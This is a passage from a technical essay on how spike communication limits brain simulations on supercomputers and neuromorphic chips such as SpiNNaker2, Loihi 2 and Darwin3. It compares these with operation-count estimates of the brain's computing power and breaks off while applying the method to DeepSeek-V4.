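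Nearly all the signals in this simulation pass between compartments of the same neuron and never leave the node. The remaining limits on the simulation's speed are the latency of exchanging spikes among so many nodes and the efficiency of the calculations inside each neuron. It is hard to tell which matters more without a breakdown of the running time. Wang and Aimone expect that simulations with realistic dendrites and learning may eventually spend more time on neurons than on synapses.

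### NEST on CPUs and GPUs

In NEST, a widely used simulator of point neurons, the bottleneck moved as programmers improved the software. *Continuous benchmarking* (2026) compared versions 3.5 and 3.8 on three models, including a model of the areas of macaque cortex involved in vision. On large numbers of nodes, delivering spikes slowed version 3.5 the most. The developers then put all spikes in a single buffer, so that threads (strands of a program that run in parallel on one node) had to wait for each other less often. Delivery became faster in every model, and communication between nodes became the greater obstacle to using more nodes. *Constructive community race* (2025), a comparison of simulators on one small piece of cortex, also reports that NEST's developers reduced the number of points at which threads wait.

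*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to reduce traffic between GPUs. Each GPU holds an "image" of every distant neuron that has targets on that GPU. When the distant neuron fires, its GPU sends a single short message, and the image passes the spike on to all the local targets. The network's load is therefore closer to source traffic than to delivered traffic.

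They tested it on a macaque model with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses. On 32 V100 GPUs, it ran 15 times slower than real time. Golosio and colleagues describe spike communication between nodes as the main bottleneck in large simulations of this kind, whether they run on CPUs or GPUs. In this case, bandwidth can hardly be the problem. Suppose every neuron fired 10 times per second and every spike went to all 31 other GPUs in a 4-byte message. Each GPU would then send about 11 megabytes per second of computing time, while a V100's network connection can carry about 6 gigabytes per second. Latency and synchronisation are more likely explanations.

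Memory again limited the size of the network. A V100 could hold only one of the model's 32 areas, whereas eight GPUs with 64 gigabytes each could hold the whole model. Golosio and colleagues project a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses for JUPITER, a German supercomputer. That is about as many neurons as the human neocortex has, with 5,000 synapses each. Such projections are based partly on trial runs in which four GPUs built their share of a much larger network without exchanging spikes. These runs show whether the network would fit in memory but not how fast it would run.

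### Does data movement set the limit?

Low arithmetic use is weaker evidence than it looks, because a processor's peak speed assumes constant matrix multiplication, and updating a neuron uses little of the matrix hardware. The figures also count only floating-point operations. CerebroSim's synapse generator uses a lot of whole-number arithmetic, which the 24.44 petaflop/s would not include.

Experiments that change one thing at a time are more convincing. The Digital Brain ran faster with simpler wiring, and CerebroSim ran faster after its programmers changed how it sent spikes and where it stored synapses. None of these changes reduced the number of synaptic events, so data movement was slowing both simulations. The figures don't show how much it would still slow them with ideal software.

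Better software has already made simulations much faster on the same machine. On the K computer, NEST took 2,482 seconds to simulate one second of a network with 11 trillion synapses. MONET took 322 seconds for a network with more than twice as many, using fewer nodes. Differences between the models may explain part of the gap, but MONET also divides a sheet of cortex into tiles so that most connections stay on the same node or reach a nearby one. According to RIKEN, MONET later simulated 45 billion neurons and 35 trillion synapses on Fugaku, and its running time stayed almost constant as the network and the number of nodes grew.

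Simulating neurons in fixed time steps also adds work that a brain doesn't do. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a program updates a neuron 10,000 times per simulated second, even if the neuron fires only once. An event-driven simulator updates a neuron only when a spike reaches it, but the simulator has to process events in the right order, which is difficult to coordinate across many processors.

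The most useful finding for estimating the brain's communication is that the volume of spikes causes little of the difficulty in simulating it. On Christiano's assumptions, the brain's entire source traffic is 108 gigabytes per second, while a single LineShine node has a network connection of 200 gigabytes per second. The difficulty comes from sending those spikes to thousands of places in small messages, then finding their synapses in memory. Delivered traffic is therefore a better guide to the load on a simulation than source traffic, but it still doesn't measure the latency and waiting that dominate some of these runs.

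### What the simulated brains can do

None of these models has human abilities. CerebroSim simulates resting activity, including one version meant to resemble epilepsy, and its synapses can't learn. Researchers adjusted the Digital Brain until its simulated blood-oxygen signals matched a scan of one man's resting brain, with an average correlation of 0.93.

They also tested the model on a task in which the same man rated how pleasant each of 30 pictures made him feel. Rather than the pictures themselves, the researchers fed the model signals inferred from scans of his visual cortex taken while he looked at them, and let the activity spread. They then predicted his ratings from the simulated activity, using a formula they had fitted to his real brain activity. The predictions correlated with his actual ratings at 0.575.

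## What spike-routing chips show

Neuromorphic chips, which imitate networks of spiking neurons in hardware, have circuits designed to send small messages to many destinations, the kind of traffic that slows down brain simulations on supercomputers. They waste much less bandwidth on each spike, and several use only a few picojoules for each synapse a spike reaches. But bandwidth is still much lower between chips than within them, and even the largest machines have room for only a tiny fraction of the brain's synapses.

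### Address-event representation

A chip has no room for a separate wire from every neuron to each of its targets. Neurons can share wires, though, because a wire can carry billions of bits per second and a neuron may fire only once a second.

The usual way to share wires is address-event representation (AER). Each neuron has a numerical address, which the chip sends along the shared wire when the neuron fires. With eight neurons, an address takes three bits. If neuron 5 fires and neuron 2 fires a millisecond later, the wire carries 101, then 010 a millisecond later. Moradi, Qiao and colleagues (2017), in *A scalable multi-core architecture with heterogeneous memory structures*, explain that the chip sends each address immediately, so the information is in the timing. The message therefore needs no timestamp.

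A unique address for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, since log₂(8.6 × 10¹⁰) is 36.3. That is 12 to 18 times the 2 to 3 bits that a cortical spike probably carries, and over three times the 11.4 bits needed to reproduce a spike's timing to the millisecond at 1 spike per second.

The address is longer because it also specifies the order in which AER sends spikes from the same millisecond, which doesn't matter. At 1 spike per second, 86 million of the brain's neurons fire in any given millisecond, and specifying their order takes up 24.9 bits of each address. The remaining 11.4 bits are the timing information. A machine could save most of the 24.9 bits by collecting a millisecond's spikes, sorting them by address and sending only the gaps between addresses, but it would have to hold each spike until the millisecond was over.

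AER still uses far fewer bits than sending one bit per neuron every millisecond to show whether it fired. That would take 1,000 bits per neuron per second, compared with 37 for AER. The two methods use the same number of bits when neurons fire 27 times per second.

### One spike through SpiNNaker2

SpiNNaker is a neuromorphic design from the University of Manchester that runs neurons as programs on many small processors, or cores. Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026), in *The SpiNNaker2 chip*, describe the second generation, developed with TU Dresden. Each chip has 152 cores and links to six neighbouring chips. A spike travels as follows:

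1. The core simulating the neuron sends a 40-bit packet. It contains a 32-bit number identifying the neuron, but no list of destinations.
2. The chip's router compares this number with a table of about 16,000 entries. Each entry has a 32-bit pattern, in which some bits can be wildcards, and a set of outputs.
3. The router copies the packet to every output in the matching entry. An output can be a core on the same chip or a link to another chip. If one is busy, the packet waits in a buffer and others can overtake it.
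4. The router on the next chip looks up the same number in its own table and does the same.
5. At each destination core, a circuit adds the number to a queue in memory without interrupting the processor. The processor wakes up every millisecond and works through the queue, delivering each spike to its synapses as in a supercomputer simulation.

Most of the fan-out therefore happens at the destination. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) compares this method, called multicast, to the branching of an axon.

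Suppose a neuron on chip A has 2,000 synapses, 200 on each of ten cores. Three of the cores are on chip A, two are on its neighbour B, and five are on chip C, which A can reach only through B.

| Method | Packets crossing links between chips | Bits, at 40 per packet |
|---|---|---|
| One packet per synapse | 2,400 | 96,000 |
| One packet per core | 12 | 480 |
| Multicast | 2 | 80 |

The links can also carry single spikes efficiently. On the short links between chips, each packet takes up 96 bits, including error checks, so the original 40 bits make up 42% of the traffic. In CerebroSim, the average message was so small that it would have used only 4 to 9% of a link's bandwidth. A SpiNNaker2 link carries 6 gigabits, or 62.5 million spikes, per second. That is enough for all the neurons on about 400 chips if each neuron fires once per second.

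Multicast requires memory for its routing tables. A full table has 16,000 entries, and their outputs take up about 2.6 megabits, with one bit per entry for each core and each of seven off-chip links. The chip has 150,000 neurons, so there are too few entries to give each neuron a separate route. Wildcards let neurons on the same core share an entry, which can cover 1,024 neurons if their numbers differ only in the last ten bits. Spikes from all of these neurons must follow the same route, so some go to cores where the neuron that sent them has no synapses.

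The 32-bit numbers are also too short for a whole human brain, since they can identify only 4.3 billion neurons. A larger machine could reuse numbers as long as no router or core handled spikes from two neurons with the same number.

### Hierarchical routing in DYNAPs

The simplest routing table lists every target of every neuron. If there are N neurons with a fan-out of F, this takes F × log₂(N) bits per neuron. For a million neurons with a fan-out of about 8,000, that is 160,000 bits each.

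DYNAPs, the chip that Moradi and colleagues designed, splits the fan-out into two stages. It groups neurons into clusters of size C. The sending neuron's table lists only the clusters it has to reach, with a short tag for each. Each cluster then broadcasts the tag to all its neurons, and the M neurons that have stored that tag accept the spike. If a cluster has as many tags as neurons, the memory per neuron is

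(F/M) × log₂(N) + M × log₂(C) bits.

The first term is the sender's list, and the second is the tags that a neuron stores as a receiver. A larger M shortens the list but means more tags. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal. With clusters of 256, that happens at M = 143, where each term is 1,145 bits and the total is about 2,300. Moradi and colleagues give a figure under 1,200 bits, which seems to include only one of the terms. With both included, the saving is still about 70-fold.

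For a brain with 86 billion neurons and a fan-out of 2,000, the same formula gives about 1,540 bits per neuron instead of 74,000. The whole table would take up 17 terabytes instead of 800.

Real wiring probably wouldn't allow such a large saving. Each neuron would reach only 21 clusters and connect to 96 of the 256 neurons in each. By the earlier estimate, a cortical neuron connects to fewer than one in 2,000 of the neurons in a patch 7 millimetres across, so its targets may be much more scattered. Each cluster would also receive spikes from about 5,300 neurons but have only 256 tags, so about 21 neurons would have to share each tag and have the same targets in that cluster.

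The routers form a hierarchy too. One level handles spikes within a core, a second connects the cores on a chip, and a third forms a mesh, or grid, between chips. A mesh needs less bandwidth than a tree but has more latency, because spikes pass through many routers. In a 32-by-32 mesh of cores, the longest route has 62 hops. A tree with four branches at every level could connect the same 1,024 cores with at most ten hops, but all the long-distance traffic would pass through the few routers near the top.

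### Meshes: TrueNorth, Loihi 2 and Darwin3

IBM's TrueNorth connects about 4,000 cores in a mesh. Each core contains a crossbar, a grid with 256 input rows and 256 neuron columns. A spike arrives on one row and reaches every neuron whose column has a connection there. The crossbar needs no list of targets, but it takes up 65,536 bits per core however few connections the network uses. It also limits each neuron to 256 inputs. Wang, Theilman and colleagues call this limit unrealistic in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025).

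Intel's Loihi 2 stores lists of connections instead, which allows neurons to have many more inputs. Scholze and colleagues list it as routing spikes from core to core without multicast. A neuron with targets on 50 cores must therefore send 50 messages, and each receiving core looks up which synapses should get the spike. The lists of destination cores and of synapses take up memory in the cores.

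Darwin3, from Zhejiang University, uses a similar pair of lists on a 24-by-24 mesh. Its packets give the destination as a number of steps across and up, so they can cross onto a neighbouring chip without a change of address. The chip compresses its lists when connections follow a pattern (Ma, Jin and colleagues, *Darwin3*, 2023). For example, if a spike goes to all 4,096 neurons on a core, the core stores their weights (the strengths of the synapses) in order and leaves out the neurons' numbers. Each number would take 12 bits, so with 8-bit weights this reduces the memory by 60%. Image-recognition networks have many such patterns, but irregular biological wiring has fewer.

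### BrainScaleS: spikes that can't wait

BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg University, represents each neuron with an analogue circuit that runs 1,000 times faster than a real neuron. The first version left its chips on an uncut silicon wafer and connected them with extra wiring on top, which avoided slower connections through a circuit board.

Heinemann and Schemmel (2026), in *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System*, propose a mesh for the second version of BrainScaleS, whose chips each have 512 neurons and 131,072 synapses. So far they have tested it only in simulation. A spike consists of a 19-bit address and 3 bits of overhead. Its arrival time determines when it affects the receiving neuron, and analogue neurons can't pause for a late spike, so the network never resends a damaged one. At the error rate they assume, a link would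 damage roughly one spike in 450 million, whereas synapses in the cortex may fail half the time.

The design has so much bandwidth that it might not need routing tables. A link can carry a billion spikes per second, and 19-bit addresses are enough for 524,288 neurons. If each neuron fires once per second of biological time, or 1,000 times per real second, together they produce about half a billion spikes per real second. A single link could carry them all, so the network could broadcast every spike to every chip and leave the fan-out to the receiving synapse circuits. Heinemann and Schemmel used broadcasting in their tests but expect the finished system to use multicast.

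### The largest machines

The figures below are capacities given by the machines' makers, except that the SpiNNaker2 neuron count multiplies one chip's capacity by 35,000.

| Machine | Chips | Neurons (billions) | Synapses (billions) | Synapses per neuron | Power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point (Loihi 2) | 1,152 | 1.15 | 128 | 111 | 2,600 |
| Darwin Monkey (Darwin3) | 960 | over 2 | over 100 | about 50 | 2,000 |
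| DarwinWafer (Darwin3) | 64 | 0.15 | 6.4 | 43 | 100 |
| SpiNNaker2, Dresden | 35,000 | 5.3 | – | – | – |
| Human brain | – | 86 | 180,000–320,000 | 2,100–3,700 | 20 |

Intel delivered Hala Point to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, and Darwin Monkey followed in August 2025. Zhejiang University gives Darwin Monkey's chip count, neuron count and power, and insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025) gives its synapse count.

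Neuron counts have grown quickly. In 2018, when the original SpiNNaker reached a million cores, Steve Furber of the University of Manchester said that, with many simplifying assumptions, it could approach 1% of the human brain's scale, according to Scientific American's *A New Supercomputer Is the World’s Fastest Brain-Mimicking Machine*. The Dresden machine has room for 6% of the brain's neurons.

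Synapse counts are much further behind. Hala Point and Darwin Monkey each have less than a thousandth of the brain's synapses, and even those figures depend on very compact storage. Scholze and colleagues list 31 megabytes of memory for each Loihi 2 chip, so Hala Point has about 36 gigabytes, or 2.2 bits per synapse. That isn't enough to store a separate 8-bit weight for each synapse, even without its target. SpiNNaker2's current software for spiking networks keeps all synapses in the cores' own memory, which is 128 kilobytes per core. A core with 1,024 neurons therefore has room for at most 64 synapses per neuron at 16 bits each. The chip can also connect to 8 gigabytes of external memory, but the software doesn't use it yet.

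### Synaptic events per second and per watt

AI Impacts estimates that the brain has 18 to 640 trillion synaptic events per second. If all of the brain's 20 watts went to these events, each would use 0.03 to 1.1 picojoules.

| Machine | Events per second (trillions) | Events per second per watt (billions) | Picojoules per event | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 18–640 | 900–32,000 | 0.03–1.1 | Estimate |
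| Hala Point | 380 | 146 | 6.8 | Peak specification, maximum power |
| DarwinWafer, throughput test | 64 | 640 | 1.6 | Measured peak, typical power |
| DarwinWafer, energy test | – | 204 | 4.9 | Measured energy |
| SpiNNaker2, one chip | 0.0018 | 1.5 | 680 | One core's measured rate × 152, estimated power |

DarwinWafer has two rows because its published figures are inconsistent. *DarwinWafer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports a peak of 64 trillion events per second, 4.9 picojoules per event and about 100 watts of power. At 4.9 picojoules each, 64 trillion events per second would use 314 watts. The energy figure probably comes from a less intense workload than the peak. At 100 watts and 4.9 picojoules per event, the wafer would process about 20 trillion events per second, just inside the brain's range.

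The SpiNNaker2 row is based on 1.25 watts, the power the chip draws when all its cores run a standard benchmark at full speed. At the same rate per chip, the Dresden machine would process 64 trillion events per second using about 44 kilowatts, not counting memory, circuit boards or cooling. No one has demonstrated this, because the software for running networks across the whole machine is still in development.

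Hala Point and DarwinWafer reach high totals by using few synapses very often. At its peak, Hala Point uses each synapse about 3,000 times per second, while the brain uses each of its synapses 0.1 to 2 times. High Graph500 scores on small graphs are limited as evidence about the brain for the same reason. But Hala Point's peak is 30 times the best rate measured on the Digital Brain's 14,012 GPUs.

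Older chips vary widely in energy per event. Ma and colleagues list 26 picojoules for TrueNorth, 23.6 for the first Loihi (from simulations before manufacture) and 11,300 for the original SpiNNaker. DYNAPs uses 0.42 picojoules, which is within the brain's range. These figures come from different methods. For an eight-core SpiNNaker2 test chip, Ma and colleagues list 10 picojoules, a small fraction of the whole-chip estimate above, so some figures may leave out power that a working machine can't avoid using.

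Much of the saving comes from keeping synapses next to the neurons that use them. Reading one 8-bit weight from the newest high-bandwidth memory takes 24 picojoules, at 3 picojoules per bit, whereas DarwinWafer uses 4.9 picojoules for the whole synaptic event.

### A fruit fly's brain on twelve chips, then one

The best test of the makers' capacity figures is a network with real wiring. In 2025 Wang and colleagues simulated the brain of an adult fruit fly on Loihi 2, using a published map of its 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They merged synapses that joined the same two neurons, which left about 15 million connections.

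Intel says one Loihi 2 chip has room for a million neurons and 111 million synapses, several times what the fly network needs, but the network took 12 chips. Most of its neurons have modest numbers of connections, but one has 10,356 inputs and another has 9,783 outputs, which are hard to fit into each core's small memory. The 12 chips have 25 bytes of memory for each connection, compared with Hala Point's nominal 2.2 bits per synapse.

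If the human brain's wiring needed as much space per synapse as the fly's, the brain would take 43 to 77 million Loihi 2 chips, using roughly 100 to 170 megawatts. Fitting the fly's wiring onto the chips was an early attempt, and better packing would lower the number. Based on Intel's count of synapses per chip, the brain would need only 1.6 to 2.9 million chips.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Advancing neuromorphic computing at the Neural Exploration and Research Lab* reports that the fly simulation ran over 100 times faster than simulations on conventional hardware. The advantage grew when fewer neurons were active, as expected of hardware that works only when spikes arrive. The test network suited this hardware well, since the researchers stimulated about 20 sugar-sensing neurons and only a few hundred others responded.

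In October 2026, *FPGAFly* reported fitting a larger map of 166,700 neurons, including those in the fly's nerve cord, onto a single FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure. The main bottleneck was memory traffic. When a neuron fires, a simple design writes one record per synapse to external memory, or about 11,200 records for the best-connected neuron, and reads them back when the spike is due. FPGAFly writes a single 64-bit record and looks up the synapses only when the spike arrives, which cuts external memory traffic by 54.5 to 57.9% without changing the results.

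This works because of two simplifications in the model. Every spike takes 18 time steps to arrive, and a neuron can't fire again for 22 steps, so it never has more than one spike on the way. Connections in a human brain have many different delays, and a long-distance axon may carry several spikes at a time.

### Bandwidth between chips

Intel gives Hala Point's memory bandwidth as 16 petabytes per second. Its bandwidth between cores is 3.5 petabytes per second, 700 times the 5 terabytes per second between chips. Each chip's share of the memory bandwidth is 14 terabytes per second, close to a Rubin GPU's 19, but its share of the bandwidth between chips is only 4.3 gigabytes per second. Rubin's network connection carries about 50 times as much.

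SpiNNaker2 has similar bandwidth between chips. Its six short links carry 36 gigabits, or 4.5 gigabytes, per second in total. The links between boards are a third as fast, and encoding uses a fifth of their capacity. Inside the chip, the network can carry 307 gigabits per second from one half to the other.

Zhu and colleagues argue that circuit boards are the main obstacle to larger neuromorphic machines, because connections through them have far less bandwidth and use far more energy than connections on a chip. DarwinWafer avoids the boards by mounting 64 chips on a single 300-millimetre piece of silicon. Zhu and colleagues used 32 of the chips to simulate a mouse brain with 9.5 million neurons and 500 million synapses, or only 53 synapses per neuron. They report a correlation of 0.645 between the simulated and biological connectivity, but this doesn't measure how well the wafer handled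 realistic traffic.

At realistic firing rates, slow links between chips may be enough. A million neurons firing once per second produce 4 megabytes of 32-bit addresses per second. A Loihi 2 chip could send each of those spikes to about 1,000 other chips before using up its bandwidth of 4.3 gigabytes per second. The brain's traffic also falls steeply with distance, so low bandwidth between chips is a reasonable choice for a machine that handles only sparse spikes. Low bandwidth is a bigger handicap for AI models that exchange large blocks of numbers.

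### Performance on AI tasks

These machines haven't matched mainstream accelerators on leading AI tasks. Scholze and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that neuromorphic demonstrations still lag behind mainstream AI. Their measurements show where SpiNNaker2 does well against an A100, a GPU from 2020:

| Calculation | SpiNNaker2 energy (mJ) | A100 energy (mJ) | SpiNNaker2 time (ms) | A100 time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
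| Small layer, few inputs | 0.064 | 1.33 | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| Larger layer, few inputs | 0.76 | 2.65 | 0.94 | 0.024 |
| Large matrix multiplication | 17.1 | 4.2 | 24.5 | 0.034 |

SpiNNaker2 uses less energy than the GPU in the first two rows, where weights are rarely reused. In the third row, the GPU uses each number many times, and SpiNNaker2 takes 720 times as long and uses four times as much energy. SpiNNaker2 spends most of its time moving data to and from external memory.

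Even the first two rows overstate SpiNNaker2's advantage when there are many inputs to process. The A100's software handled 17 inputs at a time, while SpiNNaker2's works in groups of four. Per input, SpiNNaker2's advantage shrinks from 21-fold to about 5-fold on the small layer and disappears on the larger one. The table's comparison is fairer for a device that has only one input at a time, such as a robot.

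SpiNNaker2 does better with programs designed to send few signals. One such language model used 0.065 joules per inference on SpiNNaker2, compared with 1.19 joules on an A100, but took eight times as long.

The larger machines have produced less evidence. Zhejiang University says Darwin Monkey runs a brain-inspired version of the DeepSeek language model that can solve mathematical problems, but gives no benchmark scores. Intel claims that Hala Point rivals GPUs in efficiency, with up to 15 trillion operations per second per watt. Intel's test measured speed and energy use on a very favourable workload, a network with nine-tenths of its connections removed and random noise as input. It did not show that the machine could perform a useful task.

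### The ratio of computing to bandwidth

Intel puts Hala Point's top speed at 20 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Dividing that by its memory bandwidth gives 1.25 operations per byte. Rubin performs 911 per byte in 8-bit arithmetic, about 700 times as many.

Hala Point's true ratio is probably lower still. If each of its 380 trillion synaptic operations per second is one multiplication and one addition, the machine performs only 0.76 × 10¹⁵ ordinary operations per second. The higher figure probably includes calculations the machine skips because a connection is missing or a neuron is silent, much as Graph500 scores include edges a search never checks.

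Such a low ratio suits spiking networks. A spike uses a synapse's weight only once, so extra arithmetic units in Hala Point would mostly sit idle.

Applying Hala Point's ratio to Christiano's 10¹¹ bytes per second gives an estimate of about 10¹¹ operations per second for the brain, while applying Rubin's gives about 10¹⁴. Hala Point works more like a brain, but its ratio isn't necessarily the better guide. Its engineers used simplified neurons and chose how much arithmetic to provide for each synapse, so the ratio partly reflects their assumptions about how much computing a brain needs.

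## Checking the result against operation counts

Besides communication, Carlsmith uses three methods to estimate the computing power that would match a brain. One counts the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms. Another starts with the computing power that software uses to partly imitate one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. The third calculates how many operations the brain's energy supply could physically support. The table gives Carlsmith's results.

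| Method | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Mechanisms: synapses, firing decisions and learning | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Retina, from software that detects edges and motion | 10¹²–10¹⁵ |
| Retina, from neural networks that predict its spikes | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ |
| Visual cortex, from an image classifier | 10¹³–3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Physical limits on 20 watts | at most 10¹⁹–7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication, compared with a V100 | at most 10¹⁴ |
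| Communication, converted from TEPS | 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ |

Joe Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. He relies mainly on estimates of the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms.

His figure of 10¹⁵ falls in the gap between the two communication results. Both results overlap with the mechanism count, even though they contradict each other. The mechanism count spans a factor of 10,000 and would overlap with most estimates, so this is weak support for either result.

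The physical limits can only rule out estimates. The highest limit assumes that each operation erases one bit, and the lowest assumes that it erases about 500, as an 8-bit multiplication does in today's circuits. Neither limit excludes the two communication results in the table. The lowest would exclude the most extreme conversion described earlier, 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but Carlsmith gives that limit little weight because analogue circuits may be much more efficient.

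### Counting the same spikes twice

AI Impacts calls its TEPS figure a "relatively independent complement" to estimates of the brain's computing power, including those by Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil, and Sandberg and Bostrom. That description is fairly accurate for Moravec's estimate. He assumed that each of the retina's million output cells needs ten edge or motion detections per second, at 100 calculations each, which gives 10⁹ calculations per second for the retina. His estimate doesn't use firing rates, and it uses synapse counts only as one of several ways to scale up to the whole brain.

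The claim is much weaker for the mechanism count, because that count and the TEPS figure are calculated in nearly the same way. Carlsmith multiplies 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, then by 1 to 100 operations for each spike that reaches a synapse. AI Impacts multiplies only the number of synapses by the firing rate. In the simplest model, an arriving spike adds the synapse's stored strength to the neuron's voltage, which is one operation. The mechanism count is then 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ operations per second, a range that contains the TEPS figure of 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴. This match shows only that both estimates used similar synapse counts and firing rates.

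Converting TEPS to FLOP/s requires one more number, the ratio of FLOP/s to TEPS, which is 500 to 600 for the supercomputers AI Impacts examined. If both methods use the same synapses and firing rates, the converted estimate is about 550/*k* times the synaptic part of the mechanism count, where *k* is the number of operations per synaptic event. For *k* between 1 and 100, the converted estimate is 5.5 to 550 times as high. A better measurement of firing rates would change both estimates by the same factor and leave this ratio unchanged.

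Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone* records that Marblestone, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave 10 to 100 as his best guess for *k*. He could imagine a synapse as a small machine with dozens of possible states, because its response might depend on its recent spikes, nearby ions and chemicals that adjust many synapses at once. He thought thousands of operations per event would be very strange, because a synapse has room for only a limited number of mechanisms and each is somewhat random. AI Impacts' ratio of 550 is above his range, and the ratios of 15,000 and 46,000 for Aurora and Frontier are far above it, which is a reason to distrust the machine ratios as a guide to the brain.

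The mechanism count also includes a part that doesn't depend on spikes. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for calculating whether the neuron fires, which a program may do at every time step. For 10¹¹ neurons, that adds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If the true firing rate were a tenth of the lowest assumed rate, the TEPS figure would fall tenfold, but the low end of the combined mechanism count would fall only from 2 × 10¹³ to 1.1 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

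| Input | Mechanism count | TEPS conversion | V100 comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of synapses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of neurons | Yes | No | Yes |
| Operations per synaptic event | Yes | No | No |
| Bits per spike | No | No | Yes |
| Length and number of long axons | No | No | Yes |
| A machine's ratio of computing to communication | No | Yes | Yes |

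The last three rows contain the independent evidence. Bits per spike and the figures for long axons come from separate measurements of the brain. Machine ratios come from engineering and don't depend on brain data, but they vary too much for a precise check.

The firing rate remains a weak point in all three methods. AI Impacts' rate comes from Lennie's energy budget. Carlsmith uses Lennie's figures for the brain's ATP supply to derive an upper limit of about 10²⁰ FLOP/s, assuming each operation takes at least one ATP molecule. An error in Lennie's total energy would therefore affect both the firing rate and the limit.

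### When neurons compute more than they communicate

Operation counts can rise without any change in communication if neurons perform many operations on few inputs. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano*, Christiano points out that a neuron could in principle receive an encoded hard problem, such as whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a long logical formula. The neuron's answer would be one bit regardless of how many operations it performed to find it.

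A simpler example is a neuron with 2,000 synapses, each receiving one spike per second. The table shows three ways it might combine its inputs, with totals for 86 billion such neurons.

| What happens to each arriving spike | Operations per spike | Whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron adds it to a total | 1 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| It interacts with other inputs at each fork of the dendrite | 11 | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ |
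| It interacts with every synapse on the neuron | 2,000 | 3.4 × 10¹⁷ |

The second row assumes a dendrite that repeatedly splits in two, so each signal passes about 11 forks (log₂ 2,000) on its way to the cell body. The traffic is 172 trillion traversals per second in every row, but the operation counts differ 2,000-fold.

The shape of dendrites is an argument against the third row. Activity on one dendritic branch can't have a fast, direct effect on a distant branch, so most pairs of synapses can't interact separately. Marblestone found this argument interesting and consistent with his own view, but wanted a more precise version.

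The main evidence for a high count comes from Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained an artificial neural network to imitate a detailed model of one cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers. Scaled up to the whole brain, this result implies about 10²¹ FLOP/s, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron. Carlsmith gives it little weight because a smaller network might suffice, and Marblestone wanted to know how thoroughly the researchers had searched for one. Christiano was very sceptical that a single cortical neuron could classify handwritten digits.

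Learning could also add computation without requiring extra spikes. If synapses need updating every millisecond, rather than only when a spike arrives, each operation per update adds 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

Operation counts can be very uncertain even where the traffic is fairly well known, as in the retina. An optic nerve carries about 10 megabits per second, by the earlier estimate. Moravec's estimate for the retina is 10⁹ calculations per second, while estimates based on networks that predict its spikes are 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. That is between 100 and 10 million operations for each bit sent to the brain. Moravec left out much of what the retina does, such as anticipating motion, and the networks may be larger than necessary.

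Multiplying the nerve's output by the V100's ratio of 100 operations per byte gives about 10⁸ FLOP/s, below even Moravec's figure. Using the 1.6 gigabits per second that the cones could supply gives 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The result depends on whether one measures the output of the cones or of the nerve, but both figures are far below the neural-network estimates.

### When much of the traffic is redundant

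Communication estimates may also be too high. Marblestone noted that much of neuroscience treats groups of neurons as redundant representations of a single variable. He also raised the possibility that the brain needs all its neurons to learn, but that a much smaller computation could reproduce what it does afterwards.

Suppose 100 neurons together represent the direction of a moving object. Each fires once per second and reaches the same 2,000 targets, which makes 200,000 deliveries per second. If the targets also work in groups of 100, a machine could replace the 2,000 targets with 20 variables. Sending the direction to each variable ten times a second would take 200 deliveries per second, a thousandth as many.

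The mechanism count would be too high for the same reason, since it includes an operation for every delivery. Redundancy wouldn't inflate estimates based on what software needs to perform a task, such as Carlsmith's estimate for the visual cortex. His estimate starts from a classifier that needs 10⁹ operations per image and runs ten times per second, so it doesn't depend on how many spikes the cortex uses. But it requires a guess about how much of the visual cortex does similar work. He used figures from 1% of the primary visual cortex to 10% of the whole visual cortex, and called his inputs "very made-up".

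### A running language model

Christiano suggests that any standard for counting a brain's operations should give the right answer for a computer, for which engineers already know the count. A similar test could apply the communication method to an AI model with published specifications.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two mixture-of-experts models. The larger, Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. The smaller, Flash, has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Each parameter used takes one multiplication and one addition, so Pro needs 98 billion operations per token and Flash needs 26 billion.

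The data that Pro reads from memory can be calculated as follows:

1. Each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 3,072 numbers, or 66 million parameters.
2. Each token uses 6 selected experts in each of 61 layers, for a total of 24.2 billion parameters. DeepSeek stores these in 4 bits, so they take up 12.1 gigabytes.
3. The other 24.8 billion parameters take up 24.8 gigabytes at 8 bits each. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) gives 8 bits as the usual format for these parameters in the smaller model, and Pro probably uses the same one.
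4. The total is about 37 gigabytes per token.

The next table assumes one user at 50 tokens per second and leaves out the cache of earlier tokens. The brain's figures for reading and storage assume 5 bits per synapse and 1 spike per second.

| | Flash | Pro | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations (10¹² FLOP/s) | 1.3 | 4.9 | 10–100,000 |
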